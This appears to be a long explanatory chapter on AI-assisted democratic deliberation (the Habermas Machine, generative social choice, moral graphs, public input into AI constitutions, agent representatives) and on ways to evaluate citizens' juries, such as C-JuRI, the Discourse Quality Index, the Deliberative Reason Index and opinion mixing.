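Polis can only rank statements that somebody has already written. The Habermas Machine, developed by Google DeepMind researchers, uses language models to write new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants typically worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

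1. Everyone privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
3. Members read several statements chosen in this way and rank them. Their real rankings decide the winner.
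4. Everyone privately criticises the winning statement.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and members rank those. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers compared the system with people by running 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus if the group liked their statement best. Groups preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, but the system used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and current models might do better.

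The round of criticism made a clearer difference. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. Revisions that ignored the criticisms did worse in a separate experiment, so members weren't simply favouring whatever came last.

The discussions left groups less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. But support for the majority's side grew, even though the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms a prominent place. Some people in the minority may have heard better arguments, or they may have gone along with a well-written paragraph that politely acknowledged their views. The ratings don't show which happened.

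A summary can also mention a minority view and still distort it. If a claimant writes that three weeks without money would get her evicted, "some members raised concerns about delay" is accurate but omits the eviction, which is why the delay matters. Outside judges thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the human-written ones, but saw no clear difference in whether they included the minority view. The predictions may also be worse for people who write in a dialect or hold views that were rare in the training data, in which case the system will pick drafts that suit them less.

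A dissenter can use the round of criticism to object to how the statement describes her view, but the whole group's ranking decides whether her correction survives. Organisers can add a check that the majority does not control by showing each dissenter the sentence about her view, asking whether she accepts it, and printing her own words beside it if she doesn't. This takes minutes with five people, but with a thousand, organisers could divide people into small groups and check each group's statement in the same way before combining the statements.

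### Whether common ground has to be bland

Polis and the Habermas Machine both favour statements that few people reject, so critics suspect that the statements they favour tend to mean very little. Snohomish County's one unanimous recommendation, to use AI only where it is the best solution, is consistent with that suspicion.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that vague statements attract wider support. A statement counts as vague if people disagree about what it would permit in particular cases. Its score for each case is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of raters who think the statement permits the action in question, and its overall score is the average across cases. If half the raters think "the office should use AI responsibly" permits automatic refusals, the score for that case is 1, the maximum. If 90%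 think so, the score is 0.36.

The researchers scored statements from four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Vaguer statements were no better at winning support from both groups. In the data from the Habermas Machine, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have made people somewhat less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

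This is weak evidence against the criticism. Language models stood in for human raters, and in the one comparison with actual human ratings, on rules about speech at universities, the correlation was a moderate 0.48. The researchers also didn't account for other features of the statements, such as length.

A statement can also be precise but unimportant. Everyone might agree, for example, that the welfare office should print its telephone number on every letter. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a good measure of common ground would look for approval on the salient parts of a discussion, since the most widely approved points may be less relevant. Until the software does that, an organiser can go down the ranking and ask what the office would have to do differently if it accepted each statement.

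### Choosing a set of statements

Organisers who publish only the most popular statements may publish the same view several times. Suppose 100 claimants give their opinions about AI in the welfare office. Sixty mainly want speed, 20 want a hearing and 20 want no AI at all. The five statements with the most votes could be five ways of asking for speed. A bridging score might leave out all three views, because each lacks enough support in at least one group.

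In 2023, Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed generative social choice, which picks statements as a set. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people.

1. Participants answer questions in their own words, and a language model estimates how strongly each of them would support any given statement.
2. The model looks for the statement that some 20 people would support most strongly.
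3. That statement joins the set, and the 20 people who like it best drop out of the calculation.
4. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80 people, then 60, until it has five statements.

In the example, three statements would be about speed, one about the hearing and one about refusing AI. If the model wrote statements and predicted ratings perfectly, the method would also guarantee that no 20 people could name a missing statement that all of them would rate at, say, 5 or higher while each rated the statement representing them below 5. Real models make mistakes, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their predictions are. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans said that a set of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

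Some evidence suggests that people prefer this kind of result. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from another social-choice method than by Polis's summary.

A group of 19 gets no guarantee in this example, but it would if the organisers asked for six statements instead of five. They should therefore choose the number before they see the opinions, based on how small a minority the office ought to hear from. An official who reads all five statements will know what people want, but she still has to decide which of them get what they want.

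### Moral graphs

None of these methods shows whether people would put the same value first in a different situation. A moral graph, developed by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, starts from particular situations. Its builders asked, for example, what a chatbot should say to someone who wants advice about an abortion.

A chatbot first interviews each participant about what she would pay attention to in that situation, and together they write a short description of the value behind her answer. A language model then writes stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and other participants say whether that person has become wiser. If enough say yes, the software adds an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one, for that situation only. It ranks the values much as a search engine ranks web pages by their links, so an arrow counts for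 more if it starts from a value that many arrows point to.

On the welfare question, one value might be to apply every deadline identically, and another to find out why somebody missed one. Participants might draw an arrow towards the second when a claimant could lose her home, but not for a routine change of address. This fits the views of the British juries, which wanted accuracy from a hospital and explanations from the police.

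The developers tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked near the top, although the developers gave those people no extra votes.

But asking which value is wiser assumes that one of them is. Two jurors who give different weight to speed and a hearing may both be reasonable, and an arrow makes the more popular weighting look like moral progress. The stories could strengthen that impression, because a story about someone changing her mind usually makes the change sound wise. Organisers could test for this by reversing some of the stories, and they should publish the votes for and against each arrow so readers can tell a near-unanimous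 judgement from a narrow one.

### What AI companies did with the results

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write principles for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Participants used Polis to cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, and the researchers turned the statements with wide support across the opinion groups into a public constitution. The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

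The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. So a public vote can change how a model behaves without making it less capable, although the researchers' editing of the statements may explain part of the difference.

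The public constitution left out the statements on which the opinion groups disagreed. For example, some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences, while others wanted it to put individual liberty first. The model therefore learned nothing from the public about how to handle that conflict. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

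In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. The programme helped fund generative social choice, moral graphs and *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, whose team worked with more than 1,500 Americans on guidelines for how chatbots should discuss medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final guidelines.

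Later exercises focused more on the companies' own rules and products. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked chatbot answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, then adopted some of the suggested changes and declined others. Meta and its partners held their deliberative poll on AI agents that November. A company can act more easily on comments about a rule it already has than on a list of general principles, but this approach gives the public less say over which questions come up.

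### Taking part without talking to anyone

Critics of Polis often say that voting on statements is not deliberation, and on its own it isn't. The typical participant in Gelauff's data spent about four minutes voting, and fewer than one in ten came back for a second session. Nobody had to answer an objection. Participants in the Habermas Machine do more, since they give reasons and respond to a draft, but they never speak to each other either. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should instead strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The activists and fundamentalists in Colorado needed months of meetings to reach their agreement, and they probably could not have reached it by voting on statements.

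These tools can still be useful before or after a conversation. Austria's climate assembly in 2022 took input from five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants. A welfare jury could do the same to find objections that none of its 30 members had thought of, then discuss them properly.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested having AI hold discussions in place of people. In the experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets for AI safety among four priorities. Each person tried three processes, in random order and on different topics.

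| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the participant, then argued for her in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself | 6.1 |

People liked having a representative better than leaving everything to a single AI, but liked speaking for themselves best. They rated the representative and the direct discussion about equally fair. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, the representative scored 68% of the way from the single AI to the direct discussion.

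However, "direct discussion" here meant talking to four AI agents playing invented people. No participant deliberated with another human being, so the study cannot show how a representative compares with an ordinary jury. Participants split evenly on which format they would prefer. Some found it hard to keep up with the agents, while one felt that her representative had been "steamrolled".

In an earlier stage of the project, agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which makes disagreements visible. A welfare office that used agents to discuss general principles might get a unanimous text within minutes and learn nothing about how its claimants disagree.

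The agents' influence also depended on their instructions. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents moved the group's budget closer to their own person's wishes if that person told them to write more, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Exaggerated requests helped less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on one particular model also had more influence. People who know these tricks would have an advantage over those who don't, and 80% of the participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Organisers could give every agent the same model and word limit and rotate the speaking order, but nobody has yet tested whether that is enough.

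An agent that speaks for a participant also receives the replies in their place. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and by 13.9 points after an agent had spoken for them. The difference is small, but these participants saw what their agents had discussed. Someone who sends an agent to fifty consultations will see few of the replies.

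### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Whichever method the office uses, some people will lose. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on whether people are more willing to accept a loss after hearing about the lives of those who disagree with them.

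The 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic applicants. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of the experiences behind those positions. They had to open the profiles of one likely supporter, one likely opponent and one person in between. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

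People who had seen the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how the group had reached it, by 0.77. They were also more willing to comply, by 0.34, but a difference of that size could fairly easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.06). Their opinions on the proposals did not measurably change, so they seem to have respected the result more without giving up their own views, as an organiser who records disagreement would hope.

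The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. The display also raised trust less among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people took defeat harder because they had put more into the process. If so, contributing more may not help people accept losing.

Everyone saw a page with the majority vote, the decision and a brief justification, but people without the display learned nothing about the other participants' experiences. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the recordings made the difference, or whether a written summary of those experiences would have worked nearly as well. The participants also had no real pay or job at stake, and it is easy to say that you would comply with an imaginary policy.

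To produce the losing results, the researchers chose which profiles to show so that average support in the display matched an outcome they had already decided on. The display used real recordings to show a false majority, and people still trusted the decision more. This is troubling because a welfare office could use such a display to win acceptance for a result that most claimants had voted against. The office should therefore publish the actual votes alongside the stories.

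## Judging whether a deliberation succeeded

Showing people a false majority can make them trust a decision more, so trust alone cannot show that a deliberation worked. An evaluator needs to ask separately whether the process was fair, whether the participants reasoned well, whether the result represents what they think, and whether it influenced anything.

A jury can do well on one measure and badly on another. The welfare jury might follow fair rules but spend three days repeating what everyone knew on the first morning. It might reason well, but an official might then write a report that leaves out the views of the 12 jurors on the losing side. And the office might adopt every recommendation because it had already planned to do those things.

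### A checklist of 77 items

The OECD published criteria for evaluating public deliberations in 2021, and most of them concern fairness. Frost and colleagues divide them into two groups, one of which covers design. Under the design criteria, a deliberation should have a suitable purpose, neutral framing, outside review and a clear plan for using its results. The organisers should publish who funds and governs it, and everyone should have an equal chance of being selected to take part.

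The other group covers what happens once people meet: neutral facilitation, accessible online tools, broad evidence, careful judgement, learning, equal chances to speak, respect, freedom from interference, and privacy. Members should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations, and the report should include views the majority did not support.

Evaluators can't assess a criterion such as "careful judgement" directly, so Frost and colleagues broke the criteria into 77 items that someone can check against a questionnaire, the transcripts or the organisers' documents. The items in their Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI) include whether jurors agreed that the witnesses represented a broad range of perspectives, and whether the transcripts show jurors weighing trade-offs. The researchers tried the framework on their own centre's 2023 jury on AI in health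 care.

| Result for the Australian jury | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Met, with no improvement noted | 56 |
| Met, with possible improvements noted | 11 |
| Not met | 3 |
| Not applicable | 1 |
| Added too late to test | 6 |

The jury met 67 of the 70 items that the team could assess, but the failures and gaps cluster around who shaped what the jurors saw. The organisers did not publish the names of the expert reference group or tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, and the people who chose it did not publicly declare any conflicts of interest. The six late additions are all questions for jurors, and four of them cover whether the remit was biased, whether observers interfered, whether facilitators pushed people towards a conclusion and whether the evidence covered everything important. So the trial gives the least information about a sceptic's first concern, whether anyone steered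 the jury.

An item can also count as met when some jurors are dissatisfied. Nearly a third of jurors did not think they had enough time, but that item still counts as met, with improvements noted. Three of the 28 did not agree that everyone had an equal opportunity to speak, and six commented that some people talked more than others. The researchers then dropped the word "equal" from that item for future juries. The change is reasonable because a fair discussion does not require everyone to talk for the same length of time, but it also makes the item easier to satisfy. Evaluators should decide in advance what share of jurors must agree before an item counts as met.

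Frost and colleagues picked one or two quotations per item from transcripts of more than 30 hours of recordings. These quotations show that something happened at least once, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether all jurors engaged with the evidence equally.

Four people rated the evidence in three one-hour meetings, about two years after the jury. One had been its lead moderator, and two others had helped to plan and moderate it. They invited the fourth for an independent view, but that person worked at the same research centre. This arrangement is common. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* (Takeuchi, 2021) reviewed 29 evaluations and found that independent researchers had carried out few. Insiders have the advantage that they can plan the questionnaires before the event and know what went on. A cheap compromise is for the organisers to collect the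 evidence and for outsiders to rate it. Frost and colleagues go further and suggest having an independent observer in the room.

C-JuRI is weakest on the last two of an evaluator's questions, which are whether anyone later acted on the jurors' recommendations and whether each juror thinks the published report describes his or her view. It has no item on either. Its closest items cover whether the organisers involved decision-makers, whether they told jurors how their recommendations would be used, and whether jurors had the final say over the wording.

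### Scoring what people say

Other evaluators concentrate on the discussion itself. In *Developing and applying a deductive coding framework*, Scott, Sims and colleagues (2019) proposed eight questions for assessing a jury's transcripts and recommendations, and tried them on a ten-person Australian jury about dementia screening. Four concern the discussion, such as whether jurors referred to their values and engaged with each other's views. The other four concern the recommendation, including whether the jury reached a clear one. The question about clarity suits a jury with a yes-or-no remit, like the one on dementia, but a jury that carefully recorded an even split would fail it.

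The best-known measure of discussion is the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 and first used on parliamentary debates. Trained coders score each speech on the five dimensions that Flechtner (2025) lists in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*.

| Dimension | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others interrupt the speaker | The speaker can finish |
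| Level of justification | A demand without a reason | Reasons examined in depth or from several viewpoints |
| Content of justification | Benefits to the speaker's own group | The common good, including the good of the worst off |
| Respect | Disrespect for groups, demands or counterarguments | Explicit appreciation of them |
| Constructive politics | Sticking to a position | Proposing a compromise |

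A welfare juror who says "hearings are a waste of money" scores low on most of these. A juror would score high on nearly all of them by saying, "Hearings would delay payments, which hurts everyone in the queue. But Tom's right that a file can miss things, so could we hold them only when someone is about to lose a home?"

Adding up the scores can hide a low score on one dimension behind a high score on another. The political scientist André Bächtiger, who helped create the index, and his co-authors report that the dimensions do not always go together. Across 29 parliamentary debates, the correlation between giving sophisticated reasons and respecting the other side's demands and arguments was only 0.08. In Europolis, a deliberative poll of people from across the European Union, the qualities did go together. About 28% of the 180 participants both gave a sophisticated reason and responded to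 someone else with explicit respect, while 22% gave no decent reason for their position.

The index also does not measure whether a speaker is right or sincere, so a skilled manipulator could score well. There is no agreed score above which a discussion is good enough. The constructive politics dimension causes a problem for a jury meant to record disagreement, because a juror who respectfully explains why she cannot accept any of the compromises on offer scores lower than one who proposes another. Evaluators of such a jury should report that dimension separately or leave it out.

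Researchers have since added measures that fit a jury better, such as whether people refer to each other's arguments and tell stories from experience. One, by Marlène Gerber, is whether arguments from particular social groups get a reply. On the welfare jury, that would show whether anyone answered the benefit claimants, which is more useful than knowing how many words the claimants spoke.

### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

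The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is based only on people's private survey answers, not on how they talk. In the survey, they rate 20 to 40 statements of values and beliefs, called considerations, and rank a handful of policy options. *Deliberative Reason Index* (Niemeyer and Veri, 2022) gives the calculation in four steps.

1. For every pair of participants, find how similar their ratings of the considerations are, and separately how similar their rankings of the options are. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two people place things and run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Call them *c* for considerations and *p* for preferences.
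2. Calculate the pair's distance from a perfect match: *d* = |*p* − *c*| / √2.
3. For each person, average *d* over all the pairs that include that person. If the average is *D*, the person's score is (−2*D* + λ) / λ.
4. Average everyone's scores to get the DRI for the group.

The constant λ (lambda) is the largest average distance possible in a group of that size. As the group grows, λ approaches √2/2, or about 0.71. With that value, the formula for a single pair simplifies to 1 − 2|*p* − *c*|. Here are three invented pairs from a large jury.

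| Pair | Considerations (*c*) | Preferences (*p*) | Distance (*d*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve and Femi | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Gus and Hana | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Ivo and Jess | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −1 |

Eve and Femi think alike and want much the same thing, so they score well. Gus and Hana have less in common, but they score just as well because they differ about what to do by roughly as much as they differ in outlook. Ivo and Jess agree more about what to do than any other pair, yet they get by far the worst score. Both want to keep AI out of the welfare office, but for unrelated reasons. Ivo thinks claimants deserve to deal with a human being, while Jess cares little about that and thinks the software costs too much. They might stop agreeing if the software became cheaper.

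Two people who disagreed strongly about both considerations and preferences, with correlations of −0.6 and −0.6, would score a perfect 1. This makes the DRI attractive to anyone who does not want to treat consensus as the goal. For a whole group, a score of 1 means preferences always match considerations, and 0 means no overall consistency.

It is debatable whether Ivo and Jess have done badly. They reached an incompletely theorised agreement of the kind Sunstein defends, and they may understand each other perfectly well. The DRI can't show whether they do, because it is an inference from a pattern of survey answers. They may also share a distrust of the software company that no statement in the survey covered, in which case the low score reflects a gap in the survey.

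People who nearly agree can look inconsistent too. In the scan-reading example, jurors with almost the same weights could rank the two tools in opposite orders, so their preferences would correlate at −1. DRI surveys usually have five to ten options, which makes such abrupt reversals less likely.

Researchers also have to draw the survey's statements from interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work and has no standard method. Flechtner used a language model to write them from news articles. The results cover only the people who fill in the survey. In the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues compared, 387 of the 722 participants did so, and the others may have reasoned better or worse.

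### What random answers score

In April 2026 one of the DRI's developers pointed out that the index can make random answers look consistent. When two people answer at random, both of their correlations will usually be close to zero, and therefore close to each other, so the pair looks consistent. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated groups who answered at random. The average DRI was 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100.

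Those exact figures may not apply to the formula above, because in his simulations Veri correlated each statement with each option across many people instead of comparing two people at a time. But the pairwise formula has the same problem. With 30 statements, random answers would score about 0.1 on average with five options and about 0.4 with ten. Evaluators should therefore not compare the DRI of a forum that offers ten options with that of a forum that offers five.

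Veri's correction gives less credit to pairs whose correlations are both between −0.2 and 0.2. With it, random groups of 30 score 0.13 and random groups of 100 score −0.09. In data from five Swiss forums, the correction lowered scores by at most 0.09 and did not change the conclusions, so earlier findings about gains in the DRI probably stand. However, Veri's printed formula multiplies the distance for those pairs by a fraction, which would raise their scores instead of lowering them. Anyone who programs the correction should test it on random answers first.

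*deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers free software that uses the corrected version by default. The software can also reshuffle a group's answers thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces a DRI as high as the real one. Evaluators should publish that figure next to the score. They should not read much into the second decimal place, since Niemeyer and Veri give the Bloomfield jury's starting score as −0.02 and the later comparison of 19 forums gives it as −0.07.

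### Do people see the same choice?

Another test uses only participants' rankings of the options. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Most of the Bloomfield jurors' rankings fit such a line. Evaluators can score a group by the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line.

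Suppose the welfare jury ranks three options: AI decides claims, AI advises a clerk, or AI has no role. The obvious way to line these up is from most AI to least. A juror's ranking fits this line-up unless she puts the middle option, AI advising a clerk, last. If six of the 30 jurors rank it last, the other 24 fit, or 80%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because with three options at least two thirds of any group will fit some line-up. Each person ranks only one option last, so at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the group, and everyone else fits a line-up with that option in the middle. The six who don't fit may also have thought harder than the rest. They might believe that a busy clerk will approve whatever the software suggests, so that claimants get neither a quick decision nor a proper hearing.

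Members of a group can also come to see the choice differently without changing how many of them share a common ordering of the options, as happened in the Australian poll on becoming a republic. So evaluators should report both which ordering fits the most people and how many people it fits.

### Who changes places

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether deliberation changes the order of participants when they are ranked by support for a policy, which it calls opinion mixing. For example, if four jurors rate their support for a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating, mixing has occurred if a juror who first gave a lower rating than another ends with a higher one.

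| | Ana | Bo | Cy | Di |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| After, first possibility | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| After, second possibility | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

If the jurors end up at 3, 4, 6 and 7, everyone has moved towards the middle and their order from least to most supportive is unchanged. If they instead end up at 4, 7, 3 and 6, Bo has become the strongest supporter and Cy the weakest. The average and the spread are identical in both cases because the four numbers are the same.

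Kendall's tau, a standard statistic, distinguishes the two. The evaluator takes every pair of jurors and checks whether the juror who was more supportive before deliberation is still more supportive afterwards. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four jurors make six pairs, so the drift to the middle gives (6 − 0) / 6 = 1 and the reshuffle gives (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

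Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2023 poll on generative AI, the median tau was 0.33 for the people who deliberated and 0.39 for a control group that only answered the survey twice. Deliberators changed places more than the control group on 41 of the 44 questions. In the 2022 poll on virtual worlds, they did so on 69 of 71.

The comparison with the control group matters because most of the changes in people's answers happened without any deliberation. People probably answer a question on an 11-point scale a little differently each time. In the 2022 poll, the control group's opinions also moved closer together on 69 of the 71 questions, without any discussion. An evaluator without a control group might have credited this convergence to good discussion.

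More mixing isn't always better, because tau would also be about 0 if everyone answered at random the second time, and a confusing presentation could push a group toward random answers. Tau helps rule out that a group simply drifted together, but an evaluator needs the participants' reasons to know why they moved.

### Asking whether the disagreement is legitimate

None of these scores comes from asking participants whether they accept their opponents' position as reasonable. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), the philosopher Bernard Reber includes that question among 19 indicators for citizen participation, grouped under five principles: participation, pluralism, responsibilities, deliberation, and agreements and disagreements. Under the last principle, he asks whether the organisers foresee agreement or disagreement, whether participants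 recognise it as legitimate, and whether they have democratic means of reaching it. Another indicator is whether all the ethical and political positions have been identified.

Reber wrote the list partly to assess AI tools that moderate, translate or summarise debates. For example, a summary that gives some ideas more space than others would do badly on equal consideration. His questions come without a scale, so an evaluator has to decide how to measure the answers.

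On the last day of the welfare jury, organisers could give each juror a short description of every main position, in words its supporters have approved. Jurors would then answer privately whether a sensible person who heard the same evidence could hold each view. Organisers should report the answers by side. Suppose 17 of the 18 jurors who want hearings accept the opposing view as reasonable, but only five of the 12 opponents accept the majority's view as reasonable. The combined figure of 22 out of 30, or 73%, would look healthy even though most of the losing side think the majority's position is unreasonable.

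An evaluator can use a low figure to decide where to look, but it does not prove that the deliberation failed. The seven who object may have noticed that the majority's case depends on a false claim. A high figure on both sides is the most direct evidence of meta-consensus an evaluator is likely to get.

### Three popular measures that mislead

Participants can listen closely and still have good reasons not to change their minds, although organisers often cite a change of opinion as proof that people listened. When support for AI rose among the Australian jurors, Frost and colleagues were unsure whether to count the rise as evidence of learning, since jurors could have learned just as much without changing their support. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, which is more relevant, but people can feel knowledgeable without being so. Asking a few factual questions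 before and after the deliberation would help show what jurors learned.

Opinions can also change for poor reasons. Goyal and colleagues studied a third poll, run in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other institutions, in which 617 people talked in small groups. The more support a group's members expressed for a proposal, the more the group's average opinion moved in favour, even among members who had not spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes. This pattern would appear if good arguments persuaded people, but roughly the same pattern would appear if people followed whichever side told more stories, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

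Satisfaction ratings can show whether participants felt respected or lacked time. They are a poor guide to whether the process was fair, because participants can't tell which witnesses were left out and may praise a facilitator for equality that the records don't show, as in Parisi's experiment. Questionnaires given on the last day also miss anyone who left earlier, and the residents who dropped out of the Brussels jury may well have been the least satisfied.

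Consensus can come from good reasoning, conformity or vague wording, and the final vote looks the same in each case. Ivo and Jess, for example, would vote together. The Bloomfield jurors all agreed about the damage to coral reefs on the first day, then looked into the claim and rejected it. An evaluator who only counted how many jurors agreed would have given them a perfect score before they had checked the claim.

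### When two measures disagree

The Bloomfield jury also shows how much the verdict can depend on the measure. Over four days of deliberation, single-peakedness barely changed but the DRI rose unusually far. An evaluator who relied only on single-peakedness would conclude that the deliberation had achieved almost nothing. Both results are correct. Before deliberating, the jurors already saw the options in much the same order, but their preferences did not match their values and beliefs.

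Discourse quality and the DRI conflict more sharply when AI agents deliberate with each other. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents did about as well as people on discourse quality. They gave reasons, stayed respectful and responded to each other. But the DRI rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones.

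An evaluator would judge these discussions successful from the transcripts alone, but would judge most of them failures from the surveys alone. Flechtner trusts the surveys and argues that the agents produce the manner of deliberation without much of the substance. That is plausible, since language models can easily write polite, well-justified paragraphs. But the agents also started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, so they had less disagreement to make sense of. Giving them different characters did not make their discussions develop as human ones do.

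A courteous human jury could also score well on how its members talk and poorly on how they reason. The right response is to publish both scores, since an average would describe neither the talk nor the reasoning, and to check the transcripts to find out why they differ. For example, jurors may have thanked each other for arguments that they then ignored.

### What to measure, and when

| When | What to collect | What it helps to judge |
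|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | Participants' private concerns and answers to a few factual questions; the sponsor's written plans | Learning and influence |
| After the evidence, before discussion | Private ratings of considerations and rankings of options | Reasoning |
| During the discussion | Recordings, notes on whose arguments get an answer, and a log of who leaves and why | Fairness and reasoning |
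| On the last day | The same ratings, rankings and factual questions; whether opposing views are reasonable; whether anyone felt steered or unheard | Fairness and reasoning |
| When the report is in draft | Each participant's private answer on whether it describes his or her view | Whether the result represents them |
| A year later | What the sponsor did about each recommendation | Influence |

If participants give their first rankings only after hearing the evidence, any later change reflects the discussion alone, and an evaluator can't tell how much the witnesses had already changed the rankings. In a large forum, the evaluator could find out by also asking a random half of the participants for rankings at the very start.

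A control group need not be expensive. After filling the Australian jury, the organisers had 78 eligible volunteers left over and could have asked them to answer the same surveys at home. These volunteers would not have matched the jury exactly, because the algorithm had picked the jurors for balance, but their answers would have shown how much opinions move when people take the surveys twice without deliberating.

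Influence is the hardest of the four to judge, because nobody can see what the sponsor would have done without the deliberation. The best available substitute is a record of the sponsor's plans, written and sealed before the jury meets. If the welfare office had already budgeted for hearings, its decision to introduce them is weak evidence that the jurors influenced it. If it had planned full automation and then adds hearings, citing the jurors' reasons, the evidence is much stronger. The office may also take a proposal seriously and still reject it, so the evaluator should read its published reply as well as count the proposals it adopted. Influence doesn't show whether a recommendation was good, since a sponsor can act on a bad one or ignore a good one.

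Few organisers can afford all of this. Those running a small jury with no money for transcripts or a specially written survey can still collect members' private views before and after the discussion, and ask an outsider to review them. They should also send every member the draft report and ask, "Does this describe what you think, and if not, what is missing?", because only the members can answer that. This takes a day or two.
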